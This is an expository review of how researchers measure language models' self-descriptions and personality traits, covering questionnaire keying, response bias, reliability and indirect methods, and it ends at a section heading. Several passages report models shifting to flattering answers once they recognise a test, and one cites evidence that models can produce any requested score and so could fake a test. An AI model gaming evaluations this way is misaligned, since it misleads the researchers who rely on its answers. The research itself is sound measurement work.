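# Indirect Methods for Eliciting Self-Descriptions and Trait Judgements from Language Models

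## Direct and indirect ways to ask a language model about itself

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Assistants differ in manner, with some chattier than others, and researchers have tried to measure such differences with tools that psychologists made for people. The usual tool is a direct questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they agree with statements about themselves or how accurate those statements are. Each rating is a self-report, meaning the respondent's own answer to a question about its traits or abilities. With an indirect method, researchers give the model some other task and infer the trait from the result, without asking the model to endorse a plain statement about itself.

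### One trait, several questions

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start, for example, from the questionnaire item "I am a talkative and sociable person". This is a Likert item, a single statement that the respondent rates on an ordered scale, in this case five steps from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Wang and colleagues then turn the item into a similarity judgement, which asks the respondent to suppose there is a talkative and sociable person and say how similar they are to that person.

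They offer two more rewordings, and call all of them indirect. One describes the respondent as talkative and sociable and asks whether the description is accurate. The other leaves a gap in the original sentence, which the respondent fills with a word from "never" to "always". These two are only loosely indirect, because both still ask the respondent to endorse a plain statement about itself. Ordinary direct questionnaires already use an accuracy scale. For example, the fifty-statement test that Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) gave to models in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* has a scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

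In a forced choice, the respondent chooses between statements instead of rating each one. To measure sociability, a researcher could pair "I enjoy talking to strangers" with "I finish what I start", since both sound attractive but only the first is about seeking company. A situation task describes a scenario without trait adjectives. The researcher might tell the model that it has joined a group chat in which nobody has spoken, and ask it to choose between greeting the others and waiting for an instruction. In a story task, the model might write about someone who arrives early at a party, and a rater would judge how much the character seeks company.

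These five prompts require different things of the model. The Likert item requires it to judge itself, and the situation requires it to make a decision. The story requires neither, and inferring the model's sociability from a character it invents assumes that a writer's traits show in what the writer invents.

### Scores, reliability and validity

Sociability belongs to extraversion, one of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions that most personality questionnaires for models use. Karra and colleagues gloss them by their poles:

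- Extraversion: sociable and energetic, against reserved and solitary.
- Neuroticism: sensitive and nervous, against secure and confident.
- Agreeableness: trustworthy and generous, against unreliable and boastful.
- Conscientiousness: efficient and organised, against sloppy and careless.
- Openness: inventive and curious, against dogmatic and cautious.

A respondent's score on a dimension is normally the average of its ratings on the items for that dimension. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives two neuroticism items as examples, "I worry about things" (forward) and "I keep my cool" (reverse). On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer replaces a reverse-keyed answer *x* with 6 − *x* before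 averaging. A respondent who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second therefore scores 4, the average of 4 and 4. One who answers 4 to both scores 3, the average of 4 and 2, which is the middle of the scale even though the respondent agreed with two conflicting statements. Agreeing with both is a sign of response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of what the item says. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models to this bias.

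Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives consistent results. Test-retest reliability concerns the same test on two occasions. Internal consistency concerns the items within one test, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation *r* between them,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Twelve items with an average correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.84, so alpha can be high even when the answers are not closely matched. The third check is agreement between wordings, which is probably the most informative check for language models because a small change in phrasing can change their answers.

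Internal consistency, agreement between versions and stability over time can all be high. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, built a questionnaire from patterns in models' own answers and gave it to 41 models. Its two scales had alphas between 0.82 and 0.94. Scores from three versions with no item text in common correlated at 0.84, and scores eight months apart at 0.93. Wang and colleagues, however, found that models' scores varied more than people's on retest and changed with the wording of the questions. Plisiecki and colleagues correlated scores across models, which shows whether the same models score high and low each time, while Wang and colleagues measured how much each model's own score changed when it repeated the test. Both results can hold, because models can stay in the same order even if all their scores change. The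 questionnaires also differed, and only Plisiecki and colleagues built theirs from models' answers.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait or ability. Some of that evidence comes from other measures. A sociability score should agree with other measures of sociability, and much less with measures of orderliness. The rest comes from whether the score predicts behaviour. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that answers "agree" to everything has perfect test-retest reliability, but its answers don't measure any trait. Early evidence suggests that self-report predicts behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), direct questions predicted models' behaviour less well than a forced choice between situations, and neither predicted it strongly.

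### How questionnaires came to models

Wang and colleagues trace research on personality in machines to work by Nass and colleagues in 1995 on how users read personality into a computer's fixed responses, and to a 2007 system by Mairesse and Walker that varied sentence length and vocabulary so that human raters would perceive it as extraverted or introverted. Researchers began giving questionnaires to models once models could write fluent text. In 2022 Karra and colleagues gave Big Five statements to models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models did not reliably pick an option, so the researchers let each one write freely and used a second program to classify the text. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg examined GPT-3's personality and values in the same year. Plisiecki and colleagues list that study with Pellert and colleagues (2024) and Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) as typical of a period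 in which researchers scored models as though they were human respondents. By April 2025 Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, could survey many tests borrowed from human psychology: the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and its shorter forms, the six-dimension HEXACO, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator and a short test of "dark" traits. The scores from before 2025 describe models that developers have since replaced, but the doubts from those years are still relevant. *LLMs Aren't Human*, by Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), compared the published results with six properties that define a personality trait in people, among them stability over time, consistency across situations and influence on behaviour, and concluded that models fully meet none of them.

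### Why ask indirectly

Psychologists had reasons to distrust self-report long before researchers gave questionnaires to language models. People choose answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding, and they have limited insight into themselves, so an honest answer can be wrong. Some indirect tests try to avoid both problems by measuring response times. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories, on the theory that they sort faster when they already associate the paired ideas. Other indirect tests, such as sentence completion, make their purpose less obvious.

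Pressure to look good also shapes models' answers, but it comes from developers, who train assistants to be warm, helpful and even-tempered. This training shows up in questionnaire results. Most studies that Zierahn and colleagues review find high agreeableness and conscientiousness and low neuroticism across models. Plisiecki and colleagues describe part of the pattern as socially desirable responding by proxy, in which whoever prepared the training data manages the impression the model gives. The training that makes a model describe itself as friendly also makes it act that way, a complication that does not arise in the same form with people. A pleasant answer in an indirect task may therefore reflect either the same favourable self-presentation or the model's actual disposition, and a researcher cannot tell which by changing the format alone.

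Limited introspection is a weaker reason for using indirect methods with models than with people. A psychologist assumes that a person has a trait and reports it imperfectly, but neither assumption is secure for a model. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counts a statement as evidence of an inner state only if it is about the system that produced it and depends on the state it reports. None of the small open models in that study met both conditions. Wang and colleagues argue for indirect methods because models lack self-awareness, so a direct question only brings back patterns from the training text. Sentence completion also brings back such patterns, so the argument works only if the patterns behind a completion are closer to what the model does elsewhere than those behind a direct answer, which has to be shown with evidence.

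Reaction times can indicate the strength of a mental link in people, but not in language models, whose response times depend on hardware, server load and the length of the answer. An association test for a model has to score which words the model pairs instead.

| What researchers ask the model | What it returns | How that becomes a score | Which distortion the route is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
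| Direct questionnaire: rate "I am talkative and sociable" | A number on an ordered scale | Average over items, after reversing the reverse-keyed ones | None; this is the baseline |
| Similarity: how similar are you to a talkative person? | A step from "very dissimilar" to "very similar" | Average over the described people, reversed where the person lacks the trait | Reluctance to claim or deny a trait outright |
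| Forced choice: which of two equally attractive statements fits you better? | One option | Number of choices for each trait, or a statistical model of the choices | Socially desirable responding; a habit of favouring one end of a scale |
| Reference group: how well would you do on this task, compared with most people or with other models? | A rank or percentile | Claimed standing minus measured standing; a positive gap is overplacement | Vague words such as "good", which respondents read differently |
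| Situation: nobody in the group chat has spoken; what do you do? | A chosen action or a free reply | Share of choices that express the trait | Stock self-descriptions |
| Word association: which of these words go with "me", and which with "others"? | Pairs of words | How often trait words land on the "me" side | Awareness of what the test measures |
| Story: write about someone who arrives early at a party | A text | Ratings of the text by people or by a classifier | Cues in the question; a narrow set of answers |

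Less direct methods require more inference, a drawback the table does not show. A similarity rating needs little interpretation because the question names the trait. A story needs a great deal, and the rater's own ideas about sociability affect that interpretation.

### Problems that people do not pose

Models have often already seen the test in training. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) examined 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. When the researchers hid the key word of an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models matched items to the traits they measure with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.94, while guessing on a Big Five test would score about 0.2. When asked to choose answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed by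 about 0.1 of a point, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale.

Not all of these figures show memorisation. Anyone who knows what "outgoing" means can assign the item to extraversion. And when the models were asked to reproduce an item from its number alone, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would be. The experiment's last result is more worrying, because a respondent that can produce any score on request can fake the test. Han and colleagues did not test whether models fake it without being asked.

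Models can also answer a test differently depending on the interviewer's manner, even when they recognise the test. In one experiment in *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), the researchers kept the questions constant, changed only the interviewer's manner, and ended each session with a standard seven-item anxiety questionnaire. The models recognised the questionnaire every time. When the interviewer acted as a therapeutic ally, 80% of sessions produced scores that would count as moderate or severe anxiety in a person, while no session with a neutral interviewer reached even the mild range.

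Some items also presuppose a body or a social life. Zierahn and colleagues cite "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around", and note that models often refuse to answer such tests. To address this, the instructions in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) let the model reply "N/A" when an item has no stable counterpart in an AI. This is more honest than a forced number, but two models that skip different items have in effect taken different tests.

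The problem may extend well beyond a few odd items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in questionnaire scores. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings, inner life and bodily sensations, whatever trait the questionnaire was supposed to measure. This interpretation of the dimension is only partial, because the dimension was also confounded with social desirability, and six item properties rated by humans explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to it. Even so, the finding makes it hard to interpret a raw difference in empathy scores, for example, as a difference in empathy.

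### What "you" refers to

When the question "How sociable are you?" is put to a language model rather than a person, "you" could refer to several things. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the language model, which can simulate many characters, from the Assistant, the one character that later training refines and that users normally meet. On this view, a questionnaire score describes the Assistant, much as a line of dialogue describes a character rather than the novelist. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully this view explains what assistants do. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including the weights, a single running instance and the character. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers to treat the addressee as a virtual entity tied to the memory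 thread of one conversation.

The way a language model is prompted can change how it describes itself. Šekrst followed small open models through their stages of training and found that they spoke in the first person as an AI by default only after developers trained them on example dialogues. Most of this self-description disappeared when the tuned models received a task without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Removing the markers had a larger effect than any deliberate rewording of the question. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a leading commercial assistant would lose its self-description as easily.

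An assigned persona, a character the model is told to adopt while answering, is another candidate. The model does not always adopt it fully. In examples from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Gemma 2 27B was told to be a statistician but still confirmed that it was a large language model when asked. It stayed in character after the researchers shifted its internal activity away from the Assistant.

For measurement, the most useful evidence comes from keeping the questions the same and changing whom or what the model describes. In their 41-model study, Plisiecki and colleagues had models respond to statements about distress first as themselves and then as a simulated person, and scored agreement from 0 to 1. The quarter of models least willing to claim such states averaged 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a person. The most willing quarter changed little, from 0.54 to 0.58. Under a third instruction,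 models answered about their own functional counterpart of each state. This also changed how the models ranked, and the scores correlated with the ordinary ones at only 0.60 on one scale and 0.43 on the other.

Published studies nevertheless differ in whom they instruct the model to answer as. The standard prompt in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for testing models, instructs the model to act as a given persona who is taking a survey, while the one in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* instructs it to answer as the current AI model. Scores from the two prompts describe different respondents, even if the items are identical. Similarity judgements and comparisons with a reference group have the same problem, since both contain the word "you". A situation or a story can omit the word, but the model still chooses or writes as some character,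 and a researcher who has not specified that character does not know whose sociability the score reflects.

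## How answering habits and social desirability distort direct questionnaires

Even after a researcher has decided who a model should answer as, its ratings can depend on things other than the trait. Two of these are response bias, which is unrelated to an item's content, and socially desirable responding, which depends on it. If a questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, either can raise a score by the same amount. Reverse-keyed items expose response bias but do much less against socially desirable responding.

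### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Meyer and colleagues write each answer as a sum:

*x* = *m* + *s*(*t* − *m*) + *b* + *e*

The answer *x* starts from the midpoint of the scale, *m*, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's trait level, *t*, moves the answer away from the midpoint. The direction depends on the item's sign, *s*, which is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias, *b*, pushes every answer the same way, whatever the item's sign. It is positive for a respondent who tends to agree and negative for one who tends to disagree. The last term, *e*, is noise that differs from item to item.

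Most of the noise cancels when the scorer averages over many items. Let *F* be the average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and *R* the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before any recoding. Then

*F* = *t* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *t* + *b*

Subtracting these removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

*t* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, so that on the whole it agrees both that it is outgoing and that it is reserved. Its estimated trait score, *t*, is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, slightly above the middle, and its estimated bias towards agreement, *b*, is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. A researcher would score the model as outgoing (4.2) using only the forward-keyed items, but as reserved (6 − 3.6 = 2.4) using only the reverse-keyed ones. In general, if a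 share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is *t* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*, so the bias cancels out only when half the items are reverse-keyed. With a quarter reversed, this model would score 3.75.

The same check works outside personality questionnaires. In a choice between two gambles labelled A and B, a respondent who likes risk will pick the risky one whichever label it has, while a respondent who favours the letter B will pick B even after the labels are swapped. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the idea to questions about whether to use a tool. Some models answered "yes" only 15–20% of the time when asked whether using the tool would be wise. When asked whether it would be unwise or a mistake, or whether the person should avoid it, they answered "yes" 9–26% of the time, with one exception at 43%. These models mostly answered "no" however the question was worded, so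 someone who saw only the first wording would conclude that they rarely favour using the tool, and someone who saw only the reversed wordings would conclude that they favour it about three quarters of the time or more.

### What 56 models and 20,993 people have in common, and what they don't

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. All of them took the IPIP-NEO-300, which has 60 items for each Big Five trait, 40% to 60% of them reverse-keyed. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. They also used 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and gambles, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. This made 29 instruments, counting each Big Five trait separately. In the main condition,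 the models received each item in a fresh conversation.

To find out why respondents differ, the researchers looked at how the averages *F* and *R* vary together. The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait.

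The correlation was negative among people, ranging from −0.82 for neuroticism to −0.69 for agreeableness, and positive among models, ranging from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. If trait and bias are independent, as the researchers assume, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation between respondents, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, that share is 84% for models (ρ = +0.68) and 9% for people (ρ = −0.82). Across all five traits, it is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

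These percentages mean that bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, not 81–90% of any one model's answers. Because they are ratios, even modest differences in bias can account for most of the variation when models differ little in the trait itself. That seems to be part of the explanation here, since the models' estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale while their biases varied widely. Whatever the explanation, a ranking of these models by extraversion will mostly reflect how readily each one agrees.

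Neither uniform answers nor trouble with negation explains the correlations. They were still between +0.55 and +0.74 after excluding the five models that gave the same number to every item. Leaving out the negated items also barely changed the result, even though models often handle negation badly and many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". Among the open-weight models, larger ones had slightly smaller biases, but the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait.

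The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight models on all five traits, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Across the instruments with enough items of both kinds, their average absolute bias was 0.23, against 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human respondent. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, their bias was no larger than that of the median person. That comparison makes them look somewhat better than they are, because an individual person's estimate also contains careless slips. When Meyer and colleagues compared the proprietary models with the human average, they still found more bias in the models. Ten models are too few to estimate separately how much of their variation is bias, and the researchers treat the results for this group as descriptive only. The figure of 81–90% therefore applies to a panel in which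 more than four fifths of the models are open-weight and none of those exceeds 70 billion parameters. The share among leading commercial models is not yet known.

The source of the bias is also unclear. Some models in this panel leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, whereas an eagerness to please would make models agree too much. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same with yes/no questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". It also cites work by Braun (2025) on 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, in which models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the usual human tendency. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would therefore make some scores less accurate.

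The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It treated each model as a single respondent in its default state, without personas, though what should count as one "individual" among models is unsettled. It also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. The paper says random sampling probably would not change effects of this size, but the study did not test this. The formula leaves out other habits, such as a preference for the middle or for both extremes of a scale. The panel included only models that had already been through assistant training, so the study cannot show whether that training produced the bias.

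### Why a biased test can look reliable

Response bias also makes a test look more consistent than it is. After recoding, the bias raises the score on every forward-keyed item and lowers it on every reverse-keyed one. The covariance of two items across respondents is therefore the trait variance plus the bias variance if they are keyed in the same direction, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they are keyed in opposite directions.

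If all the items on a ten-item test are forward-keyed and the trait and bias variances sum to 1, the average covariance between items is 1, whether respondents differ in trait, bias or both. If five of the items are reversed, 20 of the 45 pairs have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying. With a bias share of 84%, as for the models on neuroticism, each opposite-keyed pair has a covariance of 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68, and the average over all pairs falls to about 0.07. With the human share of 9%, the average falls only to 0.90.

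Across the 29 instruments Meyer and colleagues analysed, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' internal consistency, measured as the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally accept as evidence of a coherent trait. On the balanced instruments, consistency fell to around zero, and on one of the gambling tasks alpha was −0.52. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten combinations of settings, for example with earlier items visible or the answer options reversed, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. The gambling tasks were no better than the questionnaires, so replacing ratings with choices does not solve the problem unless the position of the risky option also varies.

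A high alpha for a model therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how the items were keyed. A low alpha on a balanced test is more informative, although it could mean either that the models hardly differ in the trait or that the items do not measure a single trait in models.

### Reproducible profiles

Other researchers have stressed how stable similar data is. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a review, calls reproducible, model-specific patterns of answers the most robust finding across studies. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* provides some of the best evidence for this finding. The study gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven instruments covering personality, moral values, thinking style and attitudes such as social dominance.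 Each model answered all 157 items five times in English and five times in Chinese.

The models differed on 19 of the 20 dimensions, and repeated runs of one model resembled each other much more than runs of different models did. Classifiers trained on four of the five runs identified which model had produced the answers in the remaining run 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The best classifiers still reached 73–78% when trained on one language and tested on the other.

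This is consistent with what Meyer and colleagues found, because response bias is reproducible too. They found that each model's bias was stable in size and direction, especially within a single questionnaire. For example, two models might both have a true score of exactly 3 on every trait, but one has a bias of +0.8 and the other −0.8. On a scale with no reverse-keyed items, they score 3.8 and 2.2. On a balanced scale both score 3.0, and on a scale with three quarters of its items reversed they score 2.6 and 3.4. The first model now appears to be high on one trait, average on another and low on a third. It will produce this profile every time, and a classifier will easily distinguish it from the other model, but the differences between its trait scores come entirely from how the items are keyed.

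In the profiling study, models could reply "N/A", and when one gave no usable answer the researchers resubmitted the item, up to five attempts in all. After that, 13.3% of items still had no answer, from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The classifiers identified the right model 67–78% of the time from the pattern of missing answers alone. That pattern is a fingerprint of the model, but it does not reveal the model's level on any of the twenty dimensions.

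Response bias cannot fully explain these profiles, though. As a group, the nine models scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and concern about harm, and low on moral disengagement, dominance and sadistic impulse. A model that agreed with everything would tend to endorse excuses for bad conduct as readily as statements about kindness. These models did not, so the content of the items must have affected their answers.

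There is also evidence that models differ individually even after the bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how exciting or how concrete each word is. They divided the variation in the ratings into four parts: what all the models agree on about a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reactions to particular words, and noise. The particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variation on average, far more than chance would produce. A model's reactions on one property were also easier to predict from its own reactions on other properties than from other models' reactions. But finding certain words more exciting than other models do is very different from being extraverted, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences carry over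 to behaviour.

The more careful profiling studies acknowledge this gap. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* treats its profiles as patterns of response and calls the validity of human tests for models provisional. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, but notes that stable responses need not indicate stable internal states.

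### Looking good

The nine models' shared profile is also flattering, and it appears in other work. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism over 20 administrations of the Big Five Inventory, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. GPT-5's extraversion score was close to the human average.

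A respondent with a flattering profile may really be conscientious, so the profile alone does not prove distortion. Psychologists have tried to detect exaggeration in people with scales full of virtuous claims. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one such claim from 1960, "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people could truthfully say "always", but the statement may be close to accurate for an assistant that developers have trained to accept correction, so the assistant's agreement is weaker evidence of exaggeration. A better approach is to change something that should not affect the trait and see whether the answers become more flattering.

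Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, did this early on, with models that developers have since replaced. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, and varied how many items appeared in one prompt. A single item gives little away, while a batch of twenty is easy to recognise as a personality test. GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction on all five traits:

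| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Size of the shift, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

With ten items per prompt instead of twenty, the average shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified five items as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Even when GPT-4 was shown only one item, telling it that it was completing a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five items at once.

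Agreement bias alone does not explain the shift. If longer batches merely made GPT-4 agree more, most of its scores should have moved in the undesirable direction on a version of the test with only reverse-keyed items. When Salecha and colleagues tried such a version, the scores still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.54 standard deviations. That is about half the usual shift, so agreement may contribute. But the researchers had reversed the items by adding negations, and this change in wording could also have weakened the effect.

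It is harder to show that the models react to being evaluated, because presenting the items together changes more than the chance that a model recognises the test. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) used the same design with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle, and asked four OpenAI models to answer as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when all the items appeared together. On the depression questionnaire, GPT-4o mini's average score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But on the alcohol questionnaire, the same model reported more drinking when it saw all the items. O'Malley notes that a longer prompt could also make the answers more clinical in style or pull extreme answers towards the middle.

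Most of GPT-4's personality scores started near the middle and moved away from it, so a pull towards the middle would not explain the change. But O'Malley's results do raise a doubt about whether the one-item answers are the honest ones. On single items, all four models gave this random member of the public scores for moderate to severe anxiety and depression, far above population averages. The difference between the two conditions shows that the score depends on how the items are presented, but not which score is closer to the truth.

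### Why balanced keying leaves desirability in the score

In the formula from Meyer and colleagues, social desirability ends up in the trait term. A respondent who wants to look agreeable will agree with "I am kind to others" and disagree with "I insult people". This moves answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, as a real difference in agreeableness would. The table compares three imaginary respondents, all with a true agreeableness of 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

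| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean (raw) | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accurately | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Leans towards agreeing by 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Presents itself as 0.9 more agreeable | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

If a questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, a model that agrees with everything can't be distinguished from one that picks the flattering answers. Adding reverse-keyed items corrects the first model's score but not the second's. The second model's estimated agreement bias is zero, which makes its inflated score look trustworthy. The estimate is zero only if the forward-keyed items are as attractive as the reverse-keyed ones are unattractive. Otherwise, some of the effect of social desirability is also counted as agreement bias.

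If bias makes up 81–90% of the variation between models, the remaining 10–19% includes any differences in how favourably the models present themselves, as well as differences in trait. How the questions were asked also matters. Meyer and colleagues showed their models one item at a time, and the models clustered near the middle of the trait scale. Salecha and colleagues found the least flattering answers in this same condition. The nine-model profiling study also sent items one at a time, but its prompt named the questionnaire, and its profiles were flattering. The comparison between Meyer and colleagues' study and the profiling study is only suggestive, because they used different models and prompts, but it fits what happened when Salecha and colleagues named the survey.

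*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) provides more direct evidence from nine newer models in the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known trait levels and filled in a Big Five questionnaire twice, first with instructions to answer honestly and then with instructions to make a really good impression. The researchers estimated trait scores from both sets of answers and divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. They flipped the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a change in the desirable direction. This flip is separate from item keying. For example, "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism but is still a desirable thing to say.

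When researchers asked models to make a good impression, rating-scale scores moved in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, and every change was statistically significant. Including both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements, and scoring them accordingly, did not prevent the distortion. The result shows how far models can shift their scores on request, but it doesn't measure how far they do so unasked.

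### Two remedies

To address response bias, researchers should reverse-key half the items on each scale, or estimate the bias and report it next to the trait. Writing good reversed items is laborious, so Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items instead, which would take less work but which nobody has tested yet. Reversing it for every item does not help, because the bias still pushes all the answers the same way. With yes/no questions, researchers may also be able to measure how much a model prefers one word when a question has no content, then subtract that preference. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites earlier work in which such calibration often succeeded.

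Countering social desirability bias requires changing what the model gains by its answer. Researchers can at least measure how susceptible a score is to this bias by giving the test with and without the test's name, or by telling the model to answer honestly in one run and to make a good impression in another. They can reduce the bias by making the model choose between equally attractive statements. To find out whether a flattering score is accurate, they need to observe what the model does.

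Fixing only the keying can make researchers trust the scores too much. Once the agreement bias is gone, a larger share of the remaining differences between models will look like trait differences, though they may still reflect how well each model has learned to present itself.

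## Asking how similar the model is to a described person

Asking a model how closely it resembles a described person can make a flattering self-description less automatic. Wang and colleagues at Tianjin University tried this and two other rewordings on 60 people and four models. They concluded that people, unlike models, grasp the core meaning of an item however it is worded. The wording did change the models' scores, sometimes by a lot. But the study measured consistency differently for people and models, and using the same statistic for both removes much of the contrast.

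### One item, four wordings

The researchers used a Chinese version of the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire with twelve items for each trait. They reworded items by moving the description from the original sentence into a template. The table shows an example for a reverse-keyed openness item.

| Version | What the respondent reads | Answers, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | I am a person who lacks imagination. | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |
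| Similarity | If there is a person who lacks imagination, how similar do you think you are to that person? | Very dissimilar to very similar |
| Accuracy | If I describe you as "You are a person who lacks imagination", do you think it is accurate? | Very inaccurate to very accurate |
| Frequency | I ___ am a person who lacks imagination. | Never, rarely, occasionally, often, always |

The researchers also rewrote the instructions to match. In the similarity version, for example, they asked respondents to read about a person's behaviour and judge how much they resembled that person.

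The frequency version can change a respondent's score as well as the item's phrasing. If an item already contains a frequency word, as in "I often take the lead", the blank replaces that word. Someone who takes the lead now and then might disagree with the original statement (a score of 2) but would choose "occasionally" in the new version (a score of 3). The middle answer also changes meaning, since someone who chooses "occasionally" for "I lack imagination" admits a lapse that a neutral answer to the original wouldn't imply.

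The study also included the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which has 93 items, each with two options. Because respondents must choose between options, the similarity version describes two people instead of one. In one original item, respondents choose between planning ahead before going somewhere and setting off and adapting. In the similarity version, they choose whether they are more like person A, who plans ahead, or person B, who sets off and adapts. In some other MBTI items, respondents choose which of two words they prefer. The similarity version of one such item describes a person who prefers "determined" and another who prefers "enthusiastic". The accuracy version uses two descriptions of the respondent instead of two people, but in the paper's example, "calm" replaces "determined". This may be a slip in the English text, but if the test itself contained the change, the two versions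 offered different choices.

With two people to choose from, a habit of agreeing has no effect, but a habit of picking A still does.

### How indirect the rewordings are

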